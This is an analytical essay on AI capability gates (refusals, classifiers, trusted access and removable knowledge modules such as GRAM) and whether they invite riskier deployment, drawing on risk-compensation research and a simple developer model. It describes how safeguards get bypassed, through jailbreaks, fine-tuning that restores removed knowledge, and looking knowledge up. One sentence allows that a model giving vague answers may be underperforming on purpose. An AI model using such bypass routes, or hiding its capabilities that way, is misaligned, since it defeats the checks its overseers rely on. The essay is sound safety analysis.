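# Whether capability-gating safeguards lead to faster and riskier AI deployment

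## What capability gates and risk compensation are

A capability gate is a safeguard that blocks specific dangerous abilities of an AI model for some or all users and leaves the rest of the model available. AI companies build gates because their strongest models are dangerous in a handful of fields, such as hacking and virology, and useful almost everywhere else. A gate that works lets a company offer the useful abilities to the public. With the gate in place, the company may also release the model sooner, and the company or its customers may give the model more work or watch it less closely. Any of these changes could offset some of the safety the gate provides. Engineers and economists have argued for decades about whether people offset the benefits of safer cars in a similar way, by driving less carefully.

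In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was strikingly good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work. The company then built a gate over the dangerous fields, and on 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that this took less than three months. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn as saying that the company released the model when it did largely because it felt more confident in its guardrails. So by the company's own account, the gate brought the release forward. It is harder to tell whether the world is safer or less safe as a result.

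### Four kinds of gate

The oldest and simplest capability gate is the trained refusal. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a deadly pathogen. But as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, the knowledge stays in the model, and a determined attacker may find a way of asking that gets it out (a "jailbreak").

A classifier is a separate AI system that screens a model's requests and answers and blocks or diverts those it flags as dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies added input and output filters against weapons-related queries to models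 they released in 2025. OpenAI switched on its safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models had reached the level of danger the safeguards were meant for.

Trusted access limits capabilities according to who the user is, unlike a classifier, which screens requests. The developer vets certain users and gives them a version of the model with some safeguards lifted. For instance, Anthropic gave cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the block on hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version, which security teams apply for through a verification programme.

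The last kind removes the knowledge itself. AE Studio worked with Anthropic to develop a research method that, during training, concentrates one field of dual-use knowledge (knowledge that can be used for good or harm) in a module, a set of model weights that the developer can delete or keep. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and says it may never do so.

In practice, developers combine these safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers for the public and trusted access for defenders, in addition to any refusals the model learned in training.

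### Risk compensation and its neighbours

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer or made it seem safer. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of distance-keeping during the COVID-19 pandemic, uses a stricter definition, in which a behaviour that lowers the objective chance of harm (wearing the mask) causes another that raises it (standing closer). Under this definition, people who would have stood closer anyway are not compensating.

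Behavioural adaptation is broader than risk compensation. It covers any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, whether it raises or lowers risk. For example, buckling a seat belt might make a driver think about crashing and drive more gently. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, thought compulsory seat belts might have this effect. He disliked the term "risk compensation" because it names an observation after an explanation that nobody has yet established, and he proposed the neutral term "human behavior feedback" instead.

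The complaint is partly right, because people do confuse the two ideas. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) found this confusion throughout research on pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), the drugs that prevent HIV infection. Many studies reported changes in sexual behaviour as risk compensation, although the change that would matter is a fall in how well the drug prevents HIV. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If the number of users jumps after a gated release such as Fable 5's, the gate may be the cause, but so may the price, since Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

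Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on how much risk a population is willing to accept. On this view, when a road becomes safer, people drive faster or pay less attention until the risk returns to the level they accept, so the only lasting remedy is to change that level. If the theory also holds for AI developers, a capability gate would not reduce risk in the long run.

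Evans compared risk homeostasis theory to belief in a flat earth, because most measured responses do not cancel the safety gain exactly, as the theory requires. Hoyes et al. defended the theory in *Risk homeostasis theory*, reporting that drivers in a simulation overcompensated for a change in risk on particular driving behaviours. That is odd support for a theory that total accident losses stay constant. The case about AI gates does not depend on the theory, because people can compensate for a safety measure, a little or a lot, without having a target level of risk.

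*From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "moral hazard" to the nineteenth-century insurance industry, where some insurers used it for arson and others for mere carelessness. Economists later settled on using it for the risk from undetected changes in behaviour that insurance causes or makes worse. The paper's example is an owner who doesn't want their building to burn but skips expensive fire protection because it is insured. Moral hazard differs from risk compensation in who bears the loss. A driver who brakes later because the brakes are better still risks being hurt, while the owner of the insured building has passed the loss to someone else.

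An AI developer that releases sooner because of a gate falls between the two. No insurer covers its losses, but if a stranger uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. The developer therefore has less reason than the driver to stop when the extra risk is no longer worth taking.

### Three things a gate might change

The most direct response to a gate is an earlier release. If the developer was holding the model back because of one dangerous field, a gate on that field removes the reason to wait. Releasing earlier adds months of use, but it also gives defenders that much less time to find and patch flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave Mythos Preview to the maintainers of critical software to give defenders a head start.

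The same gate can lead to wider or more autonomous use, which is partly the customers' decision. They may give the model more tasks, more permissions and longer stretches of unattended work. Penn, for example, spoke of Fable 5 running projects overnight.

People may also watch less closely. A company that trusts its classifiers could trim its monitoring staff, and a customer who has heard that the model is safe for general use could stop reading its output. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from older engineering disasters, says that safety features such as seat belts can lead operators to take more risks, and concludes that one has to judge a model as part of the larger system around it. Oversight can also increase. Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to help it spot new kinds of attack.

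### The arithmetic

Total risk is exposure times risk per use. Exposure is how much people use the system, measured by the number of users, tasks, permissions and hours over which harm could occur. Risk per use is the average expected harm per unit of exposure.

If a gate cuts risk per use by a share *g* and use then grows by a factor *k*, total risk becomes *k*(1 − *g*) times what it was. Total risk returns to its old level when *k* equals 1/(1 − *g*), the break-even growth in exposure. For a gate that cuts risk per use by 80 per cent, use would have to grow to 1/0.2, or five times, its old level to cancel the reduction.

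If use only triples, total risk is 3 × 0.2, or 60 per cent of the old level. The gate would have cut risk by 80 per cent had behaviour stayed the same, but it cut risk by only 40 per cent, so the change in behaviour cancelled half the expected reduction. That share, here 50 per cent, is called the offset. In general it equals (*k* − 1)(1 − *g*)/*g*, and an offset above 100 per cent means that the gate has raised total risk.

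| Cut in risk per use | Break-even growth in use | Total risk if use triples | Offset if use triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 150% of the old level | 200% |
| 80% | 5 times | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 10 times | 30% | 22% |
| 99% | 100 times | 3% | 2% |

The quality of the gate matters enormously here. The same tripling of use that wrecks a mediocre gate barely dents a very good one.

Health economists routinely make this calculation. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* takes a drug that prevents 64 per cent of infections and assumes, arbitrarily, that users' exposure rises by 20 per cent. New infections then fall to 0.36 × 1.2, or 43.2 per cent, of the old rate. The added exposure offsets about 11 per cent of the drug's benefit, and exposure would have to nearly triple to offset all of it.

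Evans wrote the same idea for roads as an equation, in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers expect if nobody alters their behaviour. The offset is −*f*. In his equation *f* can take any value, and he lists road examples for every region of the scale, from measures that did better than expected to measures that made things worse. He also warns that *f* can be found only by measuring it after the change is in place, usually with great difficulty, so anyone who has to judge a release beforehand must guess its value.

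In the formula, *g* must be the cut in all the harm that a use might cause, but a gate reduces harm only in the fields it covers. A classifier that blocks hacking requests does not stop a coding agent from deleting the wrong database. If the gated fields account for half of the total risk per use, an 80 per cent cut in those fields is a 40 per cent cut overall, and the break-even growth drops from five times to about 1.7. Weaker oversight also reduces *g*, because it raises the risk of each use without adding exposure.

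The other caution is a reason for optimism. For deliberate misuse, the relevant exposure is use by people who would do harm, which may grow far more slowly than the total number of users. A million accountants who adopt a model add almost nothing to the risk of a cyberattack, because hardly any of them will attempt one.

### More use, more harm and the right comparison

Safety measures are often meant to increase use. People want safer aircraft so that they can fly. The extra benefit may be worth a somewhat higher total harm, which a calculation that counts only harm will miss. Rojas Castro and colleagues complain that worry about risk compensation drew attention away from what PrEP did for people besides preventing infection, such as relieving constant fear. Reynolds, in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, similarly argues that even if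 technologies to cool the planet led countries to cut emissions less, people and the environment could still be better off. Jebari and colleagues add that proof of a compensating response does not settle whether to go ahead, because the response may be small and policymakers can adopt further measures to restrain it. These points are fair, but the benefits of a released model go mainly to its maker and users, while the harms may fall on people who are neither.

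A gated release can be compared with what would have happened without the gate, which may differ from what happened before it. Smeed, a pioneer of road-accident statistics, made this kind of comparison in a 1949 passage that Evans quotes. He accepted that better roads tempt motorists to drive faster, but saw no reason why there should be exactly as many accidents as there would have been without the improvement.

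The effect of an AI gate on total risk can look very different depending on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1 unit of use in restricted release and 100 in public release, that each unit of ungated use carries 1 unit of risk, and that a gate cuts risk per use by 80 per cent. Total risk is then 1 for the restricted release, 20 for a gated public release and 100 for an ungated public release. The gated release carries 80 per cent less risk than the ungated one, but 20 times as much as the restricted release.

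The right comparison depends on what the developer would have done without a gate. Before Fable's release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that general access would need highly robust safeguards that the company had yet to develop, which suggests the model would have stayed restricted for some time. But competitors were close behind and customers were waiting, so nobody can be sure it would have stayed restricted for long. On the invented numbers, the gate lowers expected risk if the chance of an ungated release was above roughly 19 per cent, and raises it if the chance was lower. If the alternative was a gated release six months later, the difference is six months of public use, plus whatever defenders would have patched in that time.

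## Establish what the gate removes and what it leaves

A developer that believes a gate cuts risk per use by 90 per cent can let use grow fivefold and still expect total risk to halve. If the gate cuts risk per use by only 60 per cent, the same growth doubles total risk. Overrating a gate can therefore lead a developer to release more widely than the gate justifies, so anyone judging a release should first find out how much the gate reduces risk if nobody changes their behaviour.

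Removing knowledge looks like the surest kind of gate, because a jailbreak cannot extract what a model never learned. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a research method for doing this, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), developed by AE Studio and Anthropic. No production model uses GRAM, but the paper's experiments test how cleanly a developer can cut one field of knowledge out of a model.

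### From unlearning to removable modules

The cheapest way to remove knowledge from a model is unlearning, in which the developer trains the model normally and then adjusts its weights until it does badly on the dangerous subject. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains that each fact shares its weights with many others, so editing one can damage unrelated knowledge. Unlearning also tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in which further training, known as fine-tuning, reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. Fine-tuning is the standard way to test whether knowledge has really gone.

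Data filtering works much better. The developer removes dangerous text before training, so the model never learns from it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on data without documents on dual-use biology, then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers. The filtered models withstood 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this fine-tuning, over ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

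Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. Their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored around chance on medical exam questions.

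But filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to offer virology only to vetted laboratories has to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

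Gradient routing is meant to give the benefits of filtering while still training on everything. For each piece of text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a set of small corrections to the model's weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these corrections so that chosen text changed only a chosen region of the network, then deleted that region.

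Researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to one region of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They deleted the region, repaired the general damage with a little ordinary training, and then retrained the model on two examples from a biothreat dataset. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, stayed 0.18 above the original on that dataset, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Most of the increase remained when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the deletion had removed more than those words.

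Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once a region of the network specialises in a subject, it contributes most to predicting related text, including unlabelled text. Training then puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the subject.

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its biology knowledge. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to restore that knowledge, the same as for a strictly filtered model. With a leading unlearning method, 13 million tokens were enough. Selective gradient masking also slowed general learning by about 6 per cent.

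They also measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the weights that stay. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught those weights about as much as 965,000 tokens would have taught an ordinary model, a leak of under 1 per cent.

### How GRAM works

GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use field. The original part of the network is called the core. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core block beside it.

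The researchers sort the training text into general text and dual-use fields. When the model trains on general text, the core makes the predictions and learns from its mistakes. Sometimes a randomly chosen module also takes part, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the predictions together, and the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from the result, but the core learns only part of the time.

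In GRAM's main experiment, the general weights still learned from about half of the dual-use batches. Anthropic's public summary simplifies this by describing those weights as temporarily frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text. GRAM therefore concentrates dual-use knowledge in the module without confining all of it there.

When the model is in use, each layer adds up the output of the core and the modules:

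output = core + *m*₁ × module₁ + *m*₂ × module₂ + …

Each module has a multiplier *m* that turns it on when set to 1 and off when set to 0. The operator can also delete a module's weights. Four modules give sixteen (2⁴) configurations from a single training run, while filtering would need sixteen runs.

Roland and colleagues raised the multiplier gradually from 0 to 1 and found that ability in the field came back smoothly, with no effect on general performance. A company could therefore sell partial access to a dangerous field by setting the multiplier between 0 and 1.

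### The compute ratio

The GRAM experiments score models by compute ratio. The researchers first train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss in each field as training goes on. They then take the model under test, measure its loss in the same field and look up when the baseline had reached that loss:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to match the tested model ÷ baseline steps in its full training

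A score of 1 means the tested model predicts text in the field as well as the finished baseline, and a score of 0.6 means it does as well as the baseline did 60 per cent of the way through training. The developer wants high scores in the fields it keeps and low scores in those it removes. The researchers prefer this score to raw loss because loss falls quickly at first and then progressively more slowly, so the same drop can represent very different amounts of training.

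A compute ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 40 per cent of the risk has been removed. A model that has finished 60 per cent of its training already writes fluently and has learned a good deal of general science, which helps it predict the text of a virology paper but may not help anyone make a virus. It might learn most of the dangerous details in the remaining 40 per cent of training, or it could have learned them early. Roland and colleagues do not convert compute ratios to risk, so their scores cannot be used as *g*, the cut in risk per use.

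### What the experiments found

The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and about two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models from scratch and tested an unlearning method called MaxEnt. They then fine-tuned each model on a small sample of the removed topics to measure how much capability returned.

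| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. Unlearning looked passable until the fine-tuning, which undid nearly all of it.

The filtered model, which never trained on the alien stories, scored 0.78, meaning it predicted them as well as the baseline did more than three-quarters of the way through training. The other stories had taught it most of what it needed. One sample shows how this happens, using a prompt about a boy named Samuel who hears a strange whirring outside his home. He finds a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, but when it is off, the model substitutes the closest thing it can still produce, tiny robots working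 in the fields.

The second experiment was more realistic. The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Across five configurations, GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general text, kept fields and removed fields, using a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect.

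The researchers trained a core on general text alone and then added small adapters (LoRA) for each field. This simpler method did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when they switched on several fields at once, which degraded the adapters but not GRAM, and in a later test with missing labels.

The removal was also shallower than the phrase "matches data filtering" suggests. A module can hold only what is routed to it or what it absorbs. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so any virology on ordinary web pages counted as general text for both GRAM and the filtered models. In a run with 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.69 on removed fields. On a similar measure, Rathi and Radford's medical model would score far below 0.01. The two measures aren't identical, but much of the difference probably comes from Rathi and Radford finding medical tokens wherever they occurred.

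The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The tested models kept virology and lost the other three fields. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size. Larger models did worse on the removed fields relative to the baseline, and fine-tuning recovered less.

Anthropic concludes that getting past the protection became relatively harder and more expensive with scale. Part of that increase comes from the test's design, because the simulated attacker always had about half a million tokens per field while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens equalled about 1.3 per cent of a field's training text at 800 million parameters, but only about 0.2 per cent at 5 billion. The results for the two largest models also come from a single run each.

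The scores are also relative to a baseline. Roland and colleagues caution in their blog post on the work that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A gate has to keep ability below a dangerous level, and a model can exceed that level even while falling further behind a baseline that keeps getting stronger.

GRAM's most promising result came when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method both had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so their models learned the dangerous fields and scored 0.85 on them, where a lower score means better removal. GRAM left all its modules on for unlabelled text and scored 0.60. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption, though they have not tested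 that explanation directly.

This matters a lot in practice because real training data is mostly unlabelled. But the missing labels are unlikely to be a random sample. A labelling system will tend to miss text that is oddly worded or buried in a document about something else. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

A developer also has to choose how often to let the core learn from the special topics. In the story experiments, never letting it learn from them gave a score of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general text, while always letting it learn gave 0.89 and 0.97. Letting the core learn therefore improves the product but weakens the gate, and a customer who knows only that a model uses GRAM cannot tell which setting the developer picked.

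### What stays behind

Nobody has shown that GRAM works at frontier scale or after instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this training could reinforce or erode the separation. Results from data filtering are somewhat encouraging, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models still lacked medical knowledge after instruction tuning and learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. But these results may not carry over to GRAM, because its core has learned from some of the dual-use text.

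The experiments also measure how well a model predicts text. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a network, and that is only loosely related to how well it predicts papers on those subjects.

Half a million tokens is a small amount of text for an attacker to train on. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 300 times as much distinct text in their own attack, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless biology dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. That cost might stop a lone amateur, but a government could easily afford it. A company can restrict fine-tuning while it hosts its own model, but not after it publishes the weights.

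An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge if the model can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a paper abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material helped against this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise warns that a model can regain missing capabilities through online search.

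On the forum LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues also posted their work, a reader raised the related worry that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself. The reply was that the developer of a hosted model can monitor what users feed it, and that making an attacker supply a large amount of virology information is better than giving it to them. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could have found it without the model.

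These answers work well for isolated facts, but less well for an agent that can read a hundred papers overnight, reconcile them and troubleshoot the result. Even by these answers, a model with a module removed still needs monitoring, so removing the module cannot justify dropping the classifiers.

The deepest problem is that dangerous knowledge is entangled with useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what a person needs to know to build a biological weapon. Removing all of it would make the model useless to biologists, but removing only the weapons material may leave enough to reconstruct what was removed. Better training methods can improve this trade-off but not eliminate it.

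Removing a module may give less protection against hacking than against the misuse of virology. Bengio and colleagues cite coding as an example of an ability that is both highly valuable and open to misuse. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. Deleting it removes knowledge of that literature, but a model that reads code very well might still spot an exploitable mistake. A removable module could therefore protect least in the field that led Anthropic to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Because protection may vary this much, *g* should be estimated separately for each field.

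### What an outsider can check

Anyone with an account on a service such as Fable 5 can test its classifier by sending requests that it should block and counting how many get through. The results apply to the product that people use, and the company can retrain the classifier when someone finds a way past it. But testers can't establish that no other way exists, because an attack they haven't tried might work.

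Ordinary access reveals much less about a removed module. If a model gives a vague answer about a virus, its weights may lack the knowledge, it may have learned to refuse, or it may be deliberately underperforming. To tell these apart, a tester has to fine-tune the model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who regard resistance to many kinds of tampering as strong evidence that a capability is absent. That evidence would be better than anything a tester can learn about a classifier, but the developer has to grant fine-tuning access. Even then, a cleverer attack might recover knowledge that the tester's attack did not.

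The tester would also need to know which text the developer routed to the module, how often the core learned from it, and what multiplier the public version uses. Developers have disclosed little of this kind of information. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering their training data gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

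If a developer keeps a module for trusted users, the dangerous weights remain on its servers, where a thief could copy them or a faulty setting could expose them to the wrong customer. A module is also slow to correct, because the developer chooses which fields it covers before training. If a new danger turns up after release, the developer has to rely on a classifier or train again.

### What "off switch" suggests

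There is evidence that, in small models, deleting a GRAM module makes the model about as bad at predicting text in a field as if its developer had left that field's labelled data out of training. The title of Anthropic's public article, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, suggests more than this. The article lists limits, including entanglement and the lack of tests on real tasks, but more people will see the title than the caveats. A buyer could take it to mean that the knowledge is either fully present or fully gone, and that with the switch off the model is safe to connect to anything. An official might even think it describes a way to shut down a runaway system, which GRAM does not provide.

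In their paper's impact statement, Roland and colleagues write that the work could help developers prevent misuse while "enabling them to deploy capable models more broadly, including to beneficial applications". Wider use is a large part of such a gate's purpose, but it also increases exposure to risk. The researchers suggest, too, that a developer could delete the dangerous modules and publish the remaining weights. If the removal later proved less thorough than the tests had indicated, nobody could recall the downloaded copies.

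## Predict how the developer will respond

A developer that has a gate must decide how capable a system to release and to how many people. In May 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a simple model of that decision, with one developer, one possible catastrophe and no competitors. Under ordinary assumptions, better safeguards make the catastrophe in the model more likely. Trammell does not claim to know whether the effect is large or small for AI, but the model is useful because it identifies the few facts about a developer that determine the answer.

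### One developer and one catastrophe

The developer chooses a quantity *C*, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it is released, or both. By then, people outside the company have already done an amount of safety work, *S*. The system either causes a catastrophe or it doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't is

survival = exp(−*C*/*S*)

Here exp(−*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*, which equals 1 when *x* is 0 and falls towards 0 as *x* grows. So more capability lowers survival, and more safety work always raises it if *C* stays the same.

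After a catastrophe the developer gets nothing. Otherwise it gets *C* + *k*. Trammell measures *C* by its value to the developer, so each extra unit of *C* adds one unit of benefit. The constant *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without the system is than the catastrophe. (It is unrelated to the *k* that stood for growth in use in the earlier arithmetic.) The developer therefore picks *C* to maximise

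exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

Adding a little more *C* has two effects. It brings one more unit of benefit per unit of *C* if there is no catastrophe. It also lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/*S* per unit, and the developer then stands to lose everything it has, *C* + *k*. The best choice is where the gain and the loss are equal, so that 1 = (*C* + *k*)/*S*. Hence

*C* = *S* − *k*

and if *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer chooses *C* = 0. Putting the chosen *C* back into the formula for survival gives

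survival = exp(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

As *S* grows, *k*/*S* shrinks and survival falls. The table shows the results for *k* = 1. Its last two columns add an upper limit of 3 on *C*, which is explained below.

| Safety work *S* | Chosen *C* | Survival | Chosen *C*, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
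| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

When *S* rises from 2 to 4, survival would rise from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer kept *C* at 1. Instead, the developer triples *C* and survival falls to 0.47, which offsets nearly 180 per cent of the potential safety gain. This choice is rational for the developer because its expected benefit rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

The result depends on *k*. If the developer considers life without the system as bad as the catastrophe, *k* is 0 and the probability of survival stays at 0.37 regardless of how much safety work anyone does. This is Wilde's risk homeostasis, but here it results from a particular preference rather than a law of behaviour. If the developer considers life without the system even worse than the catastrophe, *k* is negative and safety work raises the probability of survival, because the developer was already taking enormous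 risks. Trammell regards a positive *k* as the typical case. Most people who run AI companies presumably prefer the world of a few years ago to extinction.

A reader objected that some uses of AI plainly carry no risk of catastrophe, whereas in the formula any *C* above 0 carries some. Trammell answered that *C* = 0 stands for the most capable system that is still certain to be safe. A developer at *C* = 0 may therefore be selling plenty of software.

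### Safety work as a discount on capability

Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. Better farming makes carrots cheaper, so the shopper buys more of them. A shopper who wants a stew with a fixed ratio of both will also spend some of the savings on more potatoes, but one who is happy with either vegetable will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes.

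The developer wants both capability and survival. If *S* doubles, it can double *C* and keep the same chance of survival, so safety work reduces how much survival it must give up for each gain in capability. Safety work doesn't improve survival at *C* = 0, where survival is already certain. With a positive *k*, the developer treats capability and survival partly as substitutes, so it responds to more safety work by accepting a lower chance of survival in exchange for more capability.

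Not all safety work has to have this effect. A measure that makes a modest system much safer, but does little for a more powerful one, reduces how much capability a developer must give up to improve the odds of survival. A capability gate could be of either kind. A classifier that blocks virology questions works about as well for the millionth customer as for the first, so it reduces the added risk of wide release. It may work less well on a much stronger model, whose users can ask for help in ways the classifier wasn't trained to detect, and then it does less to reduce the added risk of greater capability.

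The size of the effect also depends on the survival curve. Trammell also considers a curve where survival is 1 − *C*²/*S*, which makes small amounts of capability almost harmless. With *k* = 1, the developer chooses *C* = 1 at *S* = 5 and *C* = 2 at *S* = 16, so survival falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Safety work still backfires, but much less than in the first table. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth for AI.

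### What happens when the gains run out

The analysis so far assumes that the developer can always gain by releasing more. A real developer runs out of customers, computing power, or things people want the system to do, so the last two columns of the table cap *C* at 3, the level the developer would choose if safety were no concern.

Survival then follows a U shape. It falls from 1 to 0.47 as *S* rises to 4, because the developer is still expanding. The developer reaches the limit at *S* = 4, and any further safety work reduces risk. Survival rises to 0.69 at *S* = 8 and 0.83 at *S* = 16. The turning point is where *S* equals the limit plus *k*. A safety programme that stops at *S* = 4 has lowered survival, and one that starts at *S* = 2 must reach *S* = 6 to return survival to its starting level.

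Trammell thinks the sudden turn is an artefact. Making aircraft 1 per cent safer would probably make pilots a little more careless, but not 1 per cent more careless. A more realistic developer would slow its expansion gradually as it approached the limit.

Aircraft are also Trammell's main example of the U. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are. Early safety improvements therefore raised the number of crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain by taking more risks in response. Even a completely reckless airline could offer passengers only a slightly cheaper ticket and save them a few minutes by skipping the safety video.

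The aviation example supports the first half of the U better than the second. Trammell cites the fall in crashes per flight, but total harm also depends on the number of flights. Few people would call the early growth of aviation a failure, since passengers got something they wanted and bore much of the risk themselves.

Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its danger keeps most people away. Trammell suggests that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it might well become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people. Motor racing may be more like heroin than aircraft, because a slightly faster car can win the race.

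The response depends on restraint, the difference between what people do now and what they would do if safety were no concern. An AI model that its developer has withheld because of one dangerous field is like heroin, whose use is heavily restrained, so a gate on that field may increase the model's use greatly. A model already on sale everywhere is more like an airliner, with little restraint left to remove. Someone judging a proposed release can ask the developer what it would release, and to whom, if the dangerous field did not exist. The difference between that answer and the developer's current release limits how much the developer can expand in response to the gate.

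### A developer that overrates its safeguards

So far, the developer in the model has known exactly how safe its system is. If it instead thinks its safeguards are twice as good as they are, it behaves as if safety work were 2*S* and chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. At *S* = 4 and *k* = 1, with no limit on *C*, it chooses 7 instead of 3. It believes survival is 0.42, but true survival is exp(−7/4), or 0.17. For a developer that judged its safeguards correctly, survival would be 0.47.

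Yet overrating the safeguards need not change whether more safety work raises or lowers survival. If the developer always overrates them by the same factor, true survival is exp(−(2 − *k*/*S*)). This is lower than it would be without the error at every level of safety work where the developer releases anything risky, but it still falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive and still rises if *k* is negative.

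The direction of the effect can change when the developer misjudges what *additional* safety work achieves. A cautious developer might think that quadrupling *S* only doubles its protection, and so act on the square root of *S*. With *k* = 1, it chooses *C* = 1 at *S* = 4 and *C* = 3 at *S* = 16, so survival rises from 0.78 to 0.83 even with no limit on *C*. A developer with the opposite bias thinks that doubling *S* quadruples its protection. It chooses *C* = 3 at *S* = 2 and *C* = 15 at *S* = 4, so survival falls from 0.22 to 0.02.

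The dangerous mistake with a capability gate is to overestimate how much this year's version improves on last year's. A developer could make this mistake by treating a fall in GRAM's compute ratio as an equal fall in danger.

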